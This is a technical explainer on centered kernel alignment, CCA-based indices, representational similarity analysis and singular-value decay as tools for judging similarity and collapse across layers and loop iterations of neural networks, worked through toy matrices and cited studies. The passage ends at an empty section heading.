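# Centered kernel alignment and singular-value decay as measures of similarity and effective rank in deep networks

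## Hidden states across layers and iterations

A deep neural network computes its output in steps, each of which produces an intermediate result in the form of a list of numbers. Researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the singular-value spectrum to measure these results and study how depth contributes to the network's computation. CKA compares two sets of results and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The singular-value spectrum describes a single set and shows how many independent directions it spreads over.

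Showing that a network has stopped making progress or thrown information away takes more evidence than CKA or the singular-value spectrum provides, mostly because of what the two measures take as input. Both conclusions are commonly drawn from these measurements, the first when successive steps score close to 1 on CKA and the second when the spectrum narrows with depth, and either may be right in a given case.

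### Layers, loops and hidden states

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes a network as a chain of functions, where each function is a layer applied to the output of the previous layer. The hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for one input. It has d entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate hidden state for each token at every layer. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer, or block, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input state. The states between blocks are usually called the residual stream, as in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning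 Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026).

In an ordinary network every layer has its own weights. A looped model instead applies the same block of layers again and again, so that its depth consists of iterations. Olszowiec, Byra and colleagues (2026), in *Same Path, Different Walk*, put the two designs side by side:

- stacked: z_t = B_t(z_{t−1}), with a new block B_t at each step
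- looped: z_t = B(z_{t−1}), with one block B throughout

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) divides a looped model into three parts: a prelude that turns the input into a first representation, a recurrent unit that runs repeatedly, and a coda that turns the last state into output probabilities. The loop often starts from zeros or random noise, and many models feed the prelude's output back in at every iteration so that the input's influence does not fade. Huginn, the language model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), can run its recurrent unit for any number of iterations at inference, so it is useful to know when further iterations are no longer worth the computation.

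The block may hold several layers. Blayney and colleagues count two layers that run eight times as sixteen virtual layers. One can compare neighbouring layers within an iteration or the same layer in successive iterations, and the two comparisons may give different results.

### The activation matrix and the choice of rows

Stacking the hidden states of n examples as rows gives the activation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Real models have hundreds or thousands of columns. Two are enough to show how everything works:

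| Example | Hidden state | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 8) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (−1, −3) |
| 4 | (2, 4) | (−3, −1) |

An example is normally one image for an image classifier, but a language model produces a hidden state for every token in a text, so researchers have to choose what counts as an example. They can keep only the last token's state, h_T, or use mean pooling, which averages the states of all T tokens, (1/T) Σ h_t. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) gives both formulas. They can also skip pooling and give every token its own row in the activation matrix.

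These choices preserve different information. In a model with causal attention, only the last token can draw on the whole text, so its state can serve as a summary. Mean pooling weights all tokens equally and, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, dilutes a signal that is active in only a few of them. With every token as a row, the matrix also contains the differences between tokens of the same text, and long texts count for more than short ones.

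Suppose that examples 1 and 2 in the table are the two tokens of one sentence and examples 3 and 4 those of another. Mean pooling turns them into (7, 7) and (3, 3). The sentences remain distinct, but whatever told the tokens within each sentence apart has gone. (Two rows can never show more than one direction of variation, so the toy case exaggerates the loss, but the same thing happens with thousands of texts.)

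Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, give the two cases different names. They compute one quantity from the tokens within a single prompt, to measure how widely the tokens spread, and another from one averaged vector per prompt, to measure how distinctly the model separates its inputs. Without such distinctions, published results can conflict, as when one group found that sentence representations in multilingual language models diverge and another found that they converge. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) attributes this conflict to the combination of pooling method and similarity index, both of which differed between the groups.

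Comparing two activation matrices also requires row i to belong to the same example in both. Their columns need not correspond or even be equal in number.

### Centring, the Gram matrix and the singular value decomposition

Centring X subtracts from each column its mean over the examples. The result is HX, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. In the table, the mean state is (5, 5), and the right-hand column shows the states after it is subtracted.

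Centring has a large effect even here. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Centring changes the cosine between examples 1 and 4 from 0.89 to −1. Nearly all their apparent similarity came from a component that all four examples share, which therefore cannot distinguish between them.

The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is the n-by-n table of dot products between rows. For the centred states it is:

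| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 6 | −6 | −10 |
| **2** | 6 | 10 | −10 | −6 |
| **3** | −6 | −10 | 10 | 6 |
| **4** | −10 | −6 | 6 | 10 |

Example 1 resembles example 2 and is the exact opposite of example 4. The neurons no longer appear in the table, and its size depends only on the number of examples, so a layer of 500 neurons can be compared with a layer of 5,000. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as an index for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They build on this by comparing the pattern of similarities between examples in one layer with the pattern in the other, without matching neurons.

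The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the activation matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. Every real matrix has such a factorization (Guillot, 2020, *The singular value decomposition*). U and V are orthogonal, meaning their columns are perpendicular and have length one, and Σ has non-negative entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The columns of V are directions in the space of neurons. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the examples as a whole extend along each direction, and U records where each example lies along those directions.

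The examples in the centred toy matrix extend furthest along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with σ₁ = √32 ≈ 5.66. They extend half as far along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2, with σ₂ = √8 ≈ 2.83. Each direction mixes both neurons. The squared singular values add up to the total squared distance of the examples from their mean, here 40, so the diagonal accounts for 80% of the variation. Dividing both singular values by the larger one gives the normalised spectrum (1, 0.5). An effective rank summarises such a spectrum in one number.

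The non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix K are the squared singular values of X (32 and 8). Centring affects both. Without it, the singular values would have been 15.2 and 2.8 instead of 5.7 and 2.8, and the same four examples would have looked far more concentrated in one direction.

### Invariance

Two activation matrices can differ in ways that do not matter. For example, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so a sensible measure should return the same score after they are reordered. Klabunde and colleagues call a similarity measure invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either matrix leaves the score unchanged. However, such a measure cannot distinguish two sets of states that differ only by one of these transformations.

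Their survey lists six groups of transformations. Permutations, the narrowest group, reorder the neurons. Orthogonal transformations also include rotations and reflections. Isotropic scaling multiplies every state by the same positive factor, and translation adds the same vector to every state. Invertible linear transformations may also stretch some directions more than others, and affine transformations combine them with translations.

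The Gram matrix shows which of these matter. If Q is orthogonal, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so a rotation leaves every entry unchanged. Doubling all states multiplies every entry by four, a factor that a suitable normalisation removes. Normalisation does not remove the effect of unequal stretching. Doubling the extent of the toy examples across the diagonal moves examples 1 and 2 to (4, 0) and (0, 4), and their dot product falls from 6 to 0.

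Researchers have disagreed about whether a similarity measure should register the stretching of some directions relative to others. One side argues that it should not, because the next layer could undo any invertible linear transformation without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions. They also prove that a measure invariant to all invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all matrices of full rank once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. That seems a decisive drawback for wide networks, and they instead require invariance only to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling.

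*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) distinguishes two ways of seeing looped models, as a deeper transformer that reuses weights or as one programme run repeatedly. In either case, the same weights receive the state at every iteration, so a rotated state is a different input to them. As an extreme example, suppose an iteration turns every centred state h into −h. The Gram matrix does not change, so CKA between the old and new states is 1. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) track relative change, the length of the change in a token's state divided by the length of the state before it. For the reversed states, the relative change is 2.

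### Two questions and four conditions

CKA shows whether the state has changed between two steps, apart from transformations to which CKA is invariant. Singular-value decay shows how many directions the state uses at a single step. Neither measure uses information about the task. People often infer four conditions from these measurements. The four are easy to confuse, and three of them depend on the task.

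Stagnation means that further layers or iterations no longer improve the representation, although the task still requires improvement. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026), for example, uses "stagnant" for late iterations that leave a looped model's depth under-used. Stagnant states can barely move, or they can keep drifting or turning without getting closer to an answer, in which case the similarity between steps may be low.

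A loop that has converged on an answer can look the same as one that never changes its state. A fixed point of a loop is a state z* that the block returns unchanged, so z* = F(z*; x) for input x. If a model solves its problem and reaches a fixed point after four iterations, iterations five to twenty will produce near-identical states even though the model is working correctly. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that similarity between steps is then high by construction and does not constrain what the model computed before reaching the fixed point. A loop can also settle on a wrong answer. Distinguishing these cases requires checking whether the output is correct and whether more computation would have improved it.

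Tokens in one sequence can also converge at different depths, so Huang and colleagues define convergence for each token separately. A single score for the whole matrix may hide tokens that are still changing. When the block has several layers, Blayney and colleagues prove that a fixed point of the whole block implies one for each layer inside it, but these fixed points may differ between layers. The state then repeats the same cycle in every iteration, so each layer's output stays the same from one iteration to the next but still differs from the outputs of neighbouring layers.

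Dimensional collapse is the concentration of hidden states in few directions, with a loss of information the task needs. The term is common in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from data without labels. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes it as redundancy between the dimensions of a representation, which is visible in the singular-value spectrum. The spectrum alone cannot show whether the lost information matters, because that depends on the task. For example, removing the shorter direction from the toy matrix changes the raw states to (7, 7), (7, 7), (3, 3) and (3, 3). This does no harm, and may even help, if the task is only to separate the first pair of examples from the second, but it makes it impossible to tell example 1 from example 2.

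The remaining condition is that all tokens become alike, which is called over-smoothing or rank collapse. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, define it by the distance of the token states from their mean, ‖X − (1/n)11ᵀX‖ < Δ for some small Δ, where X holds the uncentred states, one token per row. They add that "rank collapse" may not be the best name, because the rank can stay full however small the distance gets.

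For example, if every centred state in the toy matrix is shrunk to a hundredth of its length, the four tokens crowd around (5, 5). The singular values of the centred matrix shrink too, but their ratio remains two to one, so the normalised spectrum is still (1, 0.5). Without centring, the singular values are about 14.1 and 0.03, and the matrix appears to have a single direction. Whether this condition shows up as a low effective rank therefore depends on centring, which papers do not always report.

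In *ContraNorm*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) define complete collapse as the shrinking of all states to one point. It is usually detected by the average similarity between states, but they note that this average can stay fairly low even when the states lie in a narrow subspace. Growing similarity is not always harmful, since *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) observes that tokens need some homogeneity to share information with each other.

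## Centered kernel alignment: definition and invariances

CKA scores two layers by comparing their Gram matrices, the tables of similarity between every pair of examples. Four examples and two small layers are enough to work through the whole calculation. Take three vectors with one entry per example:

- u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which separates examples 1 and 2 from 3 and 4
- u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4
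- u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3

Each has mean zero and length one, and they are perpendicular to each other. Let layer X have two neurons with activations 3u₁ and u₂, and layer Y two neurons with activations 3u₁ and u₃:

| Example | State in X | State in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) |
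| 4 | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) |

The layers agree on one large distinction between examples and disagree on a smaller one.

### From similar examples to similar neurons

Write K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ for the two Gram matrices. A simple way to compare them is to multiply matching entries and add up the products. The sum is large when the pairs of examples that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other. Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity for this sum:

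Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The last step works because a trace stays the same when the first factor moves to the end of the product. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one neuron in Y with one neuron in X over all examples. Comparing all pairs of examples therefore gives the same number as comparing all pairs of neurons.

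In the small case, the left side has sixteen products, which add up to 81. On the right, the only pair of neurons with a nonzero dot product is the two copies of 3u₁. That dot product is 9, and its square is also 81. The identity also saves computation, since one can use whichever table is smaller. For 75,804 tokens, a Gram matrix has about 5.7 billion entries, while the table of neuron pairs for two layers of 1,000 neurons has a million.

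When X and Y are centred, dividing the sum by (n − 1)² gives the sum of all squared covariances between their neurons. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of statistical independence, extends this from dot products to other kernels, meaning other functions that score the similarity of two states:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

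Multiplying K on both sides by the centring matrix H gives every row and column a mean of zero. When K contains dot products (K = XXᵀ), this is the same as centring the states, because HXXᵀH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ. For the two layers above, HSIC is 81/9 = 9.

An HSIC of zero implies independence only for certain rich kernels. With a dot-product kernel, it means only that no neuron in one layer is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other. For example, u₂ is twice the entry-by-entry product of u₁ and u₃, so a layer containing u₁ and u₃ fully determines one containing only u₂, but their linear HSIC is zero.

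### Normalisation

Doubling every state in X multiplies K by four, and HSIC with it. CKA removes this dependence on scale:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

With dot products and centred states, the formula becomes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

In the small case, ‖XᵀX‖ = √(9² + 1²) = √82, and ‖YᵀY‖ is the same, so CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. Statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) counted at least 12 variants under the name CKA, so a published score is hard to interpret without its exact formula.

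CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a single vector. Comparing only neighbouring layers or iterations can therefore miss a large cumulative change. A score of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8.1 degrees, so ten such steps can add up to 81 degrees, which would leave a CKA of only 0.15 between the first state and the last. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out that the CKA score does not give a proper distance as it stands, though the angle does.

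*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies the ordinary distance between the two centred kernels, without normalisation. This distance keeps the scale, so it increases if one layer is a larger copy of the other, a difference CKA does not detect.

### The eigenvalue form

The singular value decomposition shows what CKA rewards. Let λᵢ be the squared singular values of X and aᵢ its left singular vectors, which record where each example lies along each direction. Let μⱼ and bⱼ be the same for Y. Then

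CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

The squared overlap (aᵢ · bⱼ)² is 1 if the principal components aᵢ and bⱼ, one from each layer, separate the examples in the same way, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA weights each squared overlap in proportion to the product of the two components' variances.

X has the left singular vectors u₁ and u₂, with squared singular values 9 and 1. Y has u₁ and u₃, with the same values. The layers share only u₁, whose weight is 9 × 9 = 81. The unshared directions, u₂ and u₃, each hold 10% of their layer's variance, but together they lower CKA by only a little more than 1%. If the singular value of u₁ is a in both layers instead of 3, CKA is a⁴/(a⁴ + 1), which is 0.5 for a = 1, 0.94 for a = 2 and 0.9999 for a = 10, although the layers always share exactly one of their two directions.

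The missing direction may be the one that the task needs. Suppose the task is to separate examples 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. The second neuron of X does this on its own. In Y, each group occupies two opposite corners of a rectangle, and no straight line separates them. A CKA of 0.99 is therefore compatible with a large difference in what the next layer can read off directly. (A nonlinear layer could still recover the distinction from Y.)

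CKA can also be low when two layers contain the same information. If we replace the second neuron of X with nine identical copies of it, the weight of u₂ rises from 1 to 9, and CKA between the old and new layers is 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes more generally that scaling or duplicating features changes how much each contributes to linear CKA.

Still, the emphasis on large directions has some empirical support. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different random starting weights and found that the directions the networks shared were mainly those with the largest eigenvalues. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 units, the networks shared about ten directions, which matches the number of classes.

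### Canonical correlation analysis and its relatives

In 2019, the main alternatives to CKA were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and another of the neurons in Y whose values correlate as strongly as possible across examples. It then repeats this, each time requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This gives a list of correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and researchers average either the correlations or their squares. For the two small layers, the correlations are 1 and 0, and the mean of their squares is 0.5.

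Because the weights can be of any size, CCA does not depend on how much variance a direction has, so a direction that is mostly noise counts as much as the one with the most variance. Two variants are meant to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the largest directions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each correlation by how strongly the corresponding sum overlaps with the neurons of X. Linear regression is another option, and its score is the share of variance in X that a linear fit from Y explains.

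| Index | Weight of each direction | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | equal | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | equal among those kept | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | overlap with the neurons of X | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | variance in X | 0.90 |
| Linear CKA | product of the variances in X and Y | 0.99 |

The same pair of layers can look half alike or almost identical, depending on how much weight the measure gives to the size of each direction. At a threshold of 90%, SVCCA would keep only u₁ and therefore return 1.

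Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the difference between linear CKA and canonical correlation through linear readouts. They take a random target with one value per example, fit the best penalised linear readout of it from each layer, and average the agreement between the two readouts over many targets. When the penalty is on the size of the readout's weights, the normalised average is linear CKA. When the penalty is on the size of the readout's output, the average is the mean squared canonical correlation, provided the layers have equal width.

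CKA's penalty makes the readout weaker along small directions. The readout of a target z is proportional to Kz, so the target u₁ produces an output nine times as large as u₂ does, and squaring gives the weights of 81 and 1. Harvey and colleagues average over targets whose values are uncorrelated between examples, which is reasonable when nobody has specified a task. But when a network is supposed to solve a particular problem, the average agreement over these targets may be a poor guide to agreement on that problem's target.

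### The argument over invariance

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either layer, while linear CKA does so only after rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Because of centring, a constant shift changes neither score. The choice between them depends on which changes in a hidden state one considers irrelevant.

Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA in 2017, favoured invariance to the wider class of invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo any such map. If that layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, biases β and a nonlinear function σ, then replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W leaves its output unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

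Kornblith and colleagues prove a theorem about wide layers. Let X and Y be n-by-p matrices of rank n, and let s be a similarity index that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. To prove this, add p − n rows to X that extend its rows to a basis, which gives a square invertible matrix X′. Construct Y′ from Y in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

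The theorem never strictly applies to centred data, which Kornblith and colleagues assume throughout, because each column of a centred matrix sums to zero and the rank is therefore at most n − 1. The same conclusion still holds if two centred matrices of equal width both have rank n − 1. Their columns then span the same space, that of all vectors with mean zero, so an invertible map again takes one matrix to the other. In the small layers, the problem sets in abruptly. Adding a third neuron with activations 0.01u₃ to X and one with activations 0.01u₂ to Y raises the mean squared canonical correlation from 0.5 to 1, while CKA stays at 0.99.

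The condition on width restricts the theorem more. Convolutional layers often have more neurons than a dataset has images, but a token-by-token analysis of a language model usually has far more rows than columns, so the theorem is not an objection to using CCA there.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also gives arguments against invariance to invertible linear transformations that do not depend on width. Gradient descent on a linear model learns the directions of largest variance first, so stretching the inputs changes what the model learns, especially if training stops early, but rotating them does not. Networks trained from different starting weights also develop similar large principal components, and distances between hidden states are useful in practice, for example in image style transfer. An index that ignores the relative scale of different directions would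 give the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest.

An index that is invariant to rotations, reflections and the rescaling of individual neurons is also invariant to every invertible linear map. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses any invertible matrix as a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection.

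These arguments are about how networks learn, whereas Raghu and colleagues were concerned with what a trained network computes, so both can be right. For someone studying a finished model, it probably matters more which changes to the hidden states its architecture can compensate for.

### What real architectures leave free

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists two changes that leave the function of such a network intact: reordering the neurons within a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor while dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. A general rotation is not one of these changes, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. CKA therefore has different invariances from these networks, since it is unchanged by any rotation of a layer's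 activations but can change when individual neurons are rescaled.

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) measured the effect of such rescaling in three ImageNet classifiers, multiplying each neuron by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusting the other weights to keep the output the same. Over 50 rescalings and 25,000 images, bias-corrected linear CKA between the last hidden layer and its rescaled copy averaged 0.91 for ResNet-152, 0.90 for DenseNet-121 and 0.94 for GoogLeNet. CCA would have returned exactly 1. How far CKA falls depends on the range of the factors, and the scores remained well above the 0.36 to 0.54 that Armenta found between different architectures. Rescaling seems to be a moderate source of error here, but large enough to make a score of 0.9 ambiguous.

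*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) constructs versions of CKA and Procrustes distance that fit the symmetries of ReLU networks. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of states remain after the best possible rotation. Networks were less similar under the stricter version of Procrustes distance than under the usual one, though the pattern across layers was largely the same.

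Rotation invariance is better justified in transformers. Many of them apply RMSNorm between blocks, which divides each state by its root-mean-square size, and a rotation does not change that size. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that one can therefore rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to get the same output. An uneven stretch changes the size of different states by different factors, so the next layer cannot simply undo it, and the argument for full linear invariance no longer holds. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) adds that in models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean over neurons, the rotation must leave the vector of ones unchanged.

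However, this freedom covers only a single rotation applied to the whole stream, because each block adds its output to the state it received and both must be rotated in the same way. CKA is also unchanged by a different rotation at each layer or iteration. That is appropriate when comparing two separately trained models, whose neurons have no common orientation. But between two depths of the same model, a rotation is a real change to the state, as in the earlier case of an iteration that reverses every centred state. The original argument for rotation invariance does not cover comparisons between depths, which are the ones that matter for stagnation.

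Another test of similarity is whether one network can use another's hidden states. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik et al. (2021) took two image classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights, and used a single affine layer (a linear map plus a shift) to feed the hidden states of one into the remaining layers of the other. With ResNet-20, the combined network came close to the original accuracy at most layers. They then connected a network to itself through a layer that started as the identity map, and trained that layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for successfully matched pairs of ResNets, and accuracy hardly changed.

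They also note the reverse case, where rotating the states at the connection leaves CKA unchanged but usually makes them useless to the layers that follow. A trained connection is therefore a better guide than CKA or CCA to whether a network could still use a set of states.

### The layer-matching test

CKA owes much of its popularity to a 2019 experiment by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, starting each network from different random weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A good similarity index should pick the layer at the same position. Excluding the output layer left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

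They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, and the states can be taken at four points in each sublayer.

| Index | CNNs, % correct | Transformers, % correct (range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
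| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |

On the CNNs, the CCA family performed at about chance level or worse, while linear CKA was almost perfect. CKA with an RBF kernel did comparably well at most bandwidths. Normalisation was essential, since linear HSIC, which lacks it, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

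This ranking largely reverses in the Transformers. Linear CKA outperformed the CCA family only for states taken after the learned rescaling of each channel. For states taken after the residual connection, which most studies of language models use, it found the right sublayer 73.6% of the time, against 95.2% for the mean squared canonical correlation. Kornblith and colleagues did find that, after the rescaling step, CKA shows attention sublayers resembling each other more than they resemble feedforward ones. This pattern recurs across networks, and CCA does not reveal it. But the near-perfect score that made CKA the standard choice is specific to small CNNs.

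The test also depends only on the order of the scores. An index passes if the correct layer scores higher than the other candidates, whether that score is 0.4 or 0.99, so the test doesn't provide a threshold above which two layers count as the same.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), long before CKA reached machine learning. RSA builds a table of distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli, one table for each brain area or network, and compares the tables. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

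The squared distance between states i and j is Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ along each column, so multiplying D on both sides by the centring matrix H removes them and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 occurs in both of the matrices being compared, so it doesn't affect their cosine. RSA is therefore identical to linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the distance matrices and compares them by their cosine. The proof also works for other kernels, with distances defined from the kernel by the same formula.

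Most RSA studies leave out the centring, which can change the score considerably. If three examples lie at 1, −1 and 0 on a line in one network and at 1, 1 and −2 in another, their positions are uncorrelated and CKA is 0. Without centring, the score is the cosine between the squared distances, (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), which is 1/3. Williams notes that three points in a plane cannot score below 1/3 without centring, so an uncentred score of 1/3 may indicate no similarity.

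The equivalence does not hold for versions of RSA that compare distances by rank correlation. In Armenta's rescaling experiment, rank-based RSA was lower than CKA for ResNet-152 (0.84 against 0.91) and higher for GoogLeNet (0.96 against 0.94).

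## The RBF kernel and the choice of bandwidth

The usual alternative to the dot product in CKA is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, or Gaussian kernel, which scores two states by the distance between them:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ sets the distance scale over which the kernel's similarity score falls. Identical states score 1, states σ apart score 0.61, and states 3σ apart score 0.01. Beyond that, all scores are close to 0. Williams describes this as a saturating transformation, which preserves small distances and flattens large ones. Dot products are unbounded, so linear CKA depends mostly on the examples furthest from the mean, whereas RBF CKA depends more on which examples are near neighbours.

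The RBF kernel can also detect nonlinear relationships. For example, linear CKA is 0 between a layer containing u₁ and u₃ and a layer containing only u₂. The first layer places the four examples at the corners of a square, and the second places each pair of opposite corners at one end of a line. With 250 examples at each corner, RBF CKA is 0.17 if σ equals the median distance between examples and 0.54 if σ is 0.4 times the median. Pairing the examples at random would give less than 0.002 on average.

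The emphasis on near neighbours can also hide a difference between layers. In both of the small layers X and Y, examples 1 and 2 are close together, as are examples 3 and 4. The layers differ only in how the two distant pairs are oriented relative to each other. Their linear CKA is 0.988, while their RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance is 0.9998.

### The median heuristic

A bandwidth of 5 may be small for one layer and large for another. Kornblith and colleagues therefore set σ as a fraction of the median distance between examples, separately for each layer. Doubling every state in a layer doubles the distances and their median, so the ratio in the exponent stays the same. This makes RBF CKA invariant to uniform scaling, as linear CKA is. Papers usually quote σ as a multiple of the median, so σ = 0.4 means 0.4 times the median distance.

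The invariance depends on computing the median separately for each layer. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026), which compares models of different kinds of data, uses one bandwidth for both models, set from the median of their pooled distances. If we compare X with a copy scaled up by a factor of ten, a pooled median gives a score of 0.85 instead of 1, because the shared bandwidth is too wide for X and too narrow for the copy. This is a problem for comparisons across depth if the norms of the states grow from layer to layer.

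Other conventions give similar bandwidths. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, sets σ² to the median squared distance in each representation. This is the same as σ = 1 in units of the median distance, because squaring does not change the order of distances. If a paper instead writes the kernel as exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²) and sets γ to one over the squared median, the missing factor of 2 makes σ about 0.71 in the same units.

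### Bandwidths close to zero

As σ shrinks, the similarity between any two distinct states goes to 0, while each state's similarity to itself stays at 1. If no two rows coincide, the Gram matrix of every layer therefore tends to the identity matrix I. Centring turns I into H, so

CKA → tr(HH) / √(tr(HH) · tr(HH)) = 1

for any pair of representations, even two unrelated networks. At a small enough bandwidth, each example resembles only itself, and all layers have that in common.

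Shuffling the rows of one layer shows how much of a score comes from this effect, because it destroys any real correspondence between examples. The average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula. Averaging the centred Gram matrix L_c = HLH over shuffles leaves a multiple of H, so with K_c = HKH the average CKA is

tr(K_c) tr(L_c) / ((n − 1) ‖K_c‖ ‖L_c‖)

This quantity is the geometric mean of the two kernels' participation ratios (a form of effective rank), divided by n − 1. For X and Y, it is 0.41 with the linear kernel, and 0.58 at σ = 0.4 and 0.94 at σ = 0.2 with the RBF kernel.

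The effect also occurs with real models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision and language models at several bandwidths. At σ = 0.1 the raw scores were close to 1, but no significant alignment remained after they calibrated the scores against shuffled data. The same distortion would make successive iterations of a looped model look nearly identical whatever the loop was doing, so a high RBF score at a very small bandwidth is not evidence of stagnation.

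Some studies, such as *MIRCID*, use an unbiased estimate of HSIC, which sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero. This removes the self-similarities that make the score drift towards 1, but very small bandwidths are still not useful. At these bandwidths, the entry for the closest pair of examples is much larger than all the others. With many examples, the score then tends to 1 if the same pair is closest in both layers and to nearly 0 otherwise.

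All this assumes a fixed number of examples. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) analyzes the limit in which the examples become dense while the bandwidth shrinks. RBF CKA then tends to an integral over the local geometry of the two networks, which describes how each network stretches small changes in the input. A small bandwidth can therefore be informative if many examples still lie within one bandwidth of each other. In a high-dimensional space, that may require more examples than are available.

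### Large bandwidths and linear CKA

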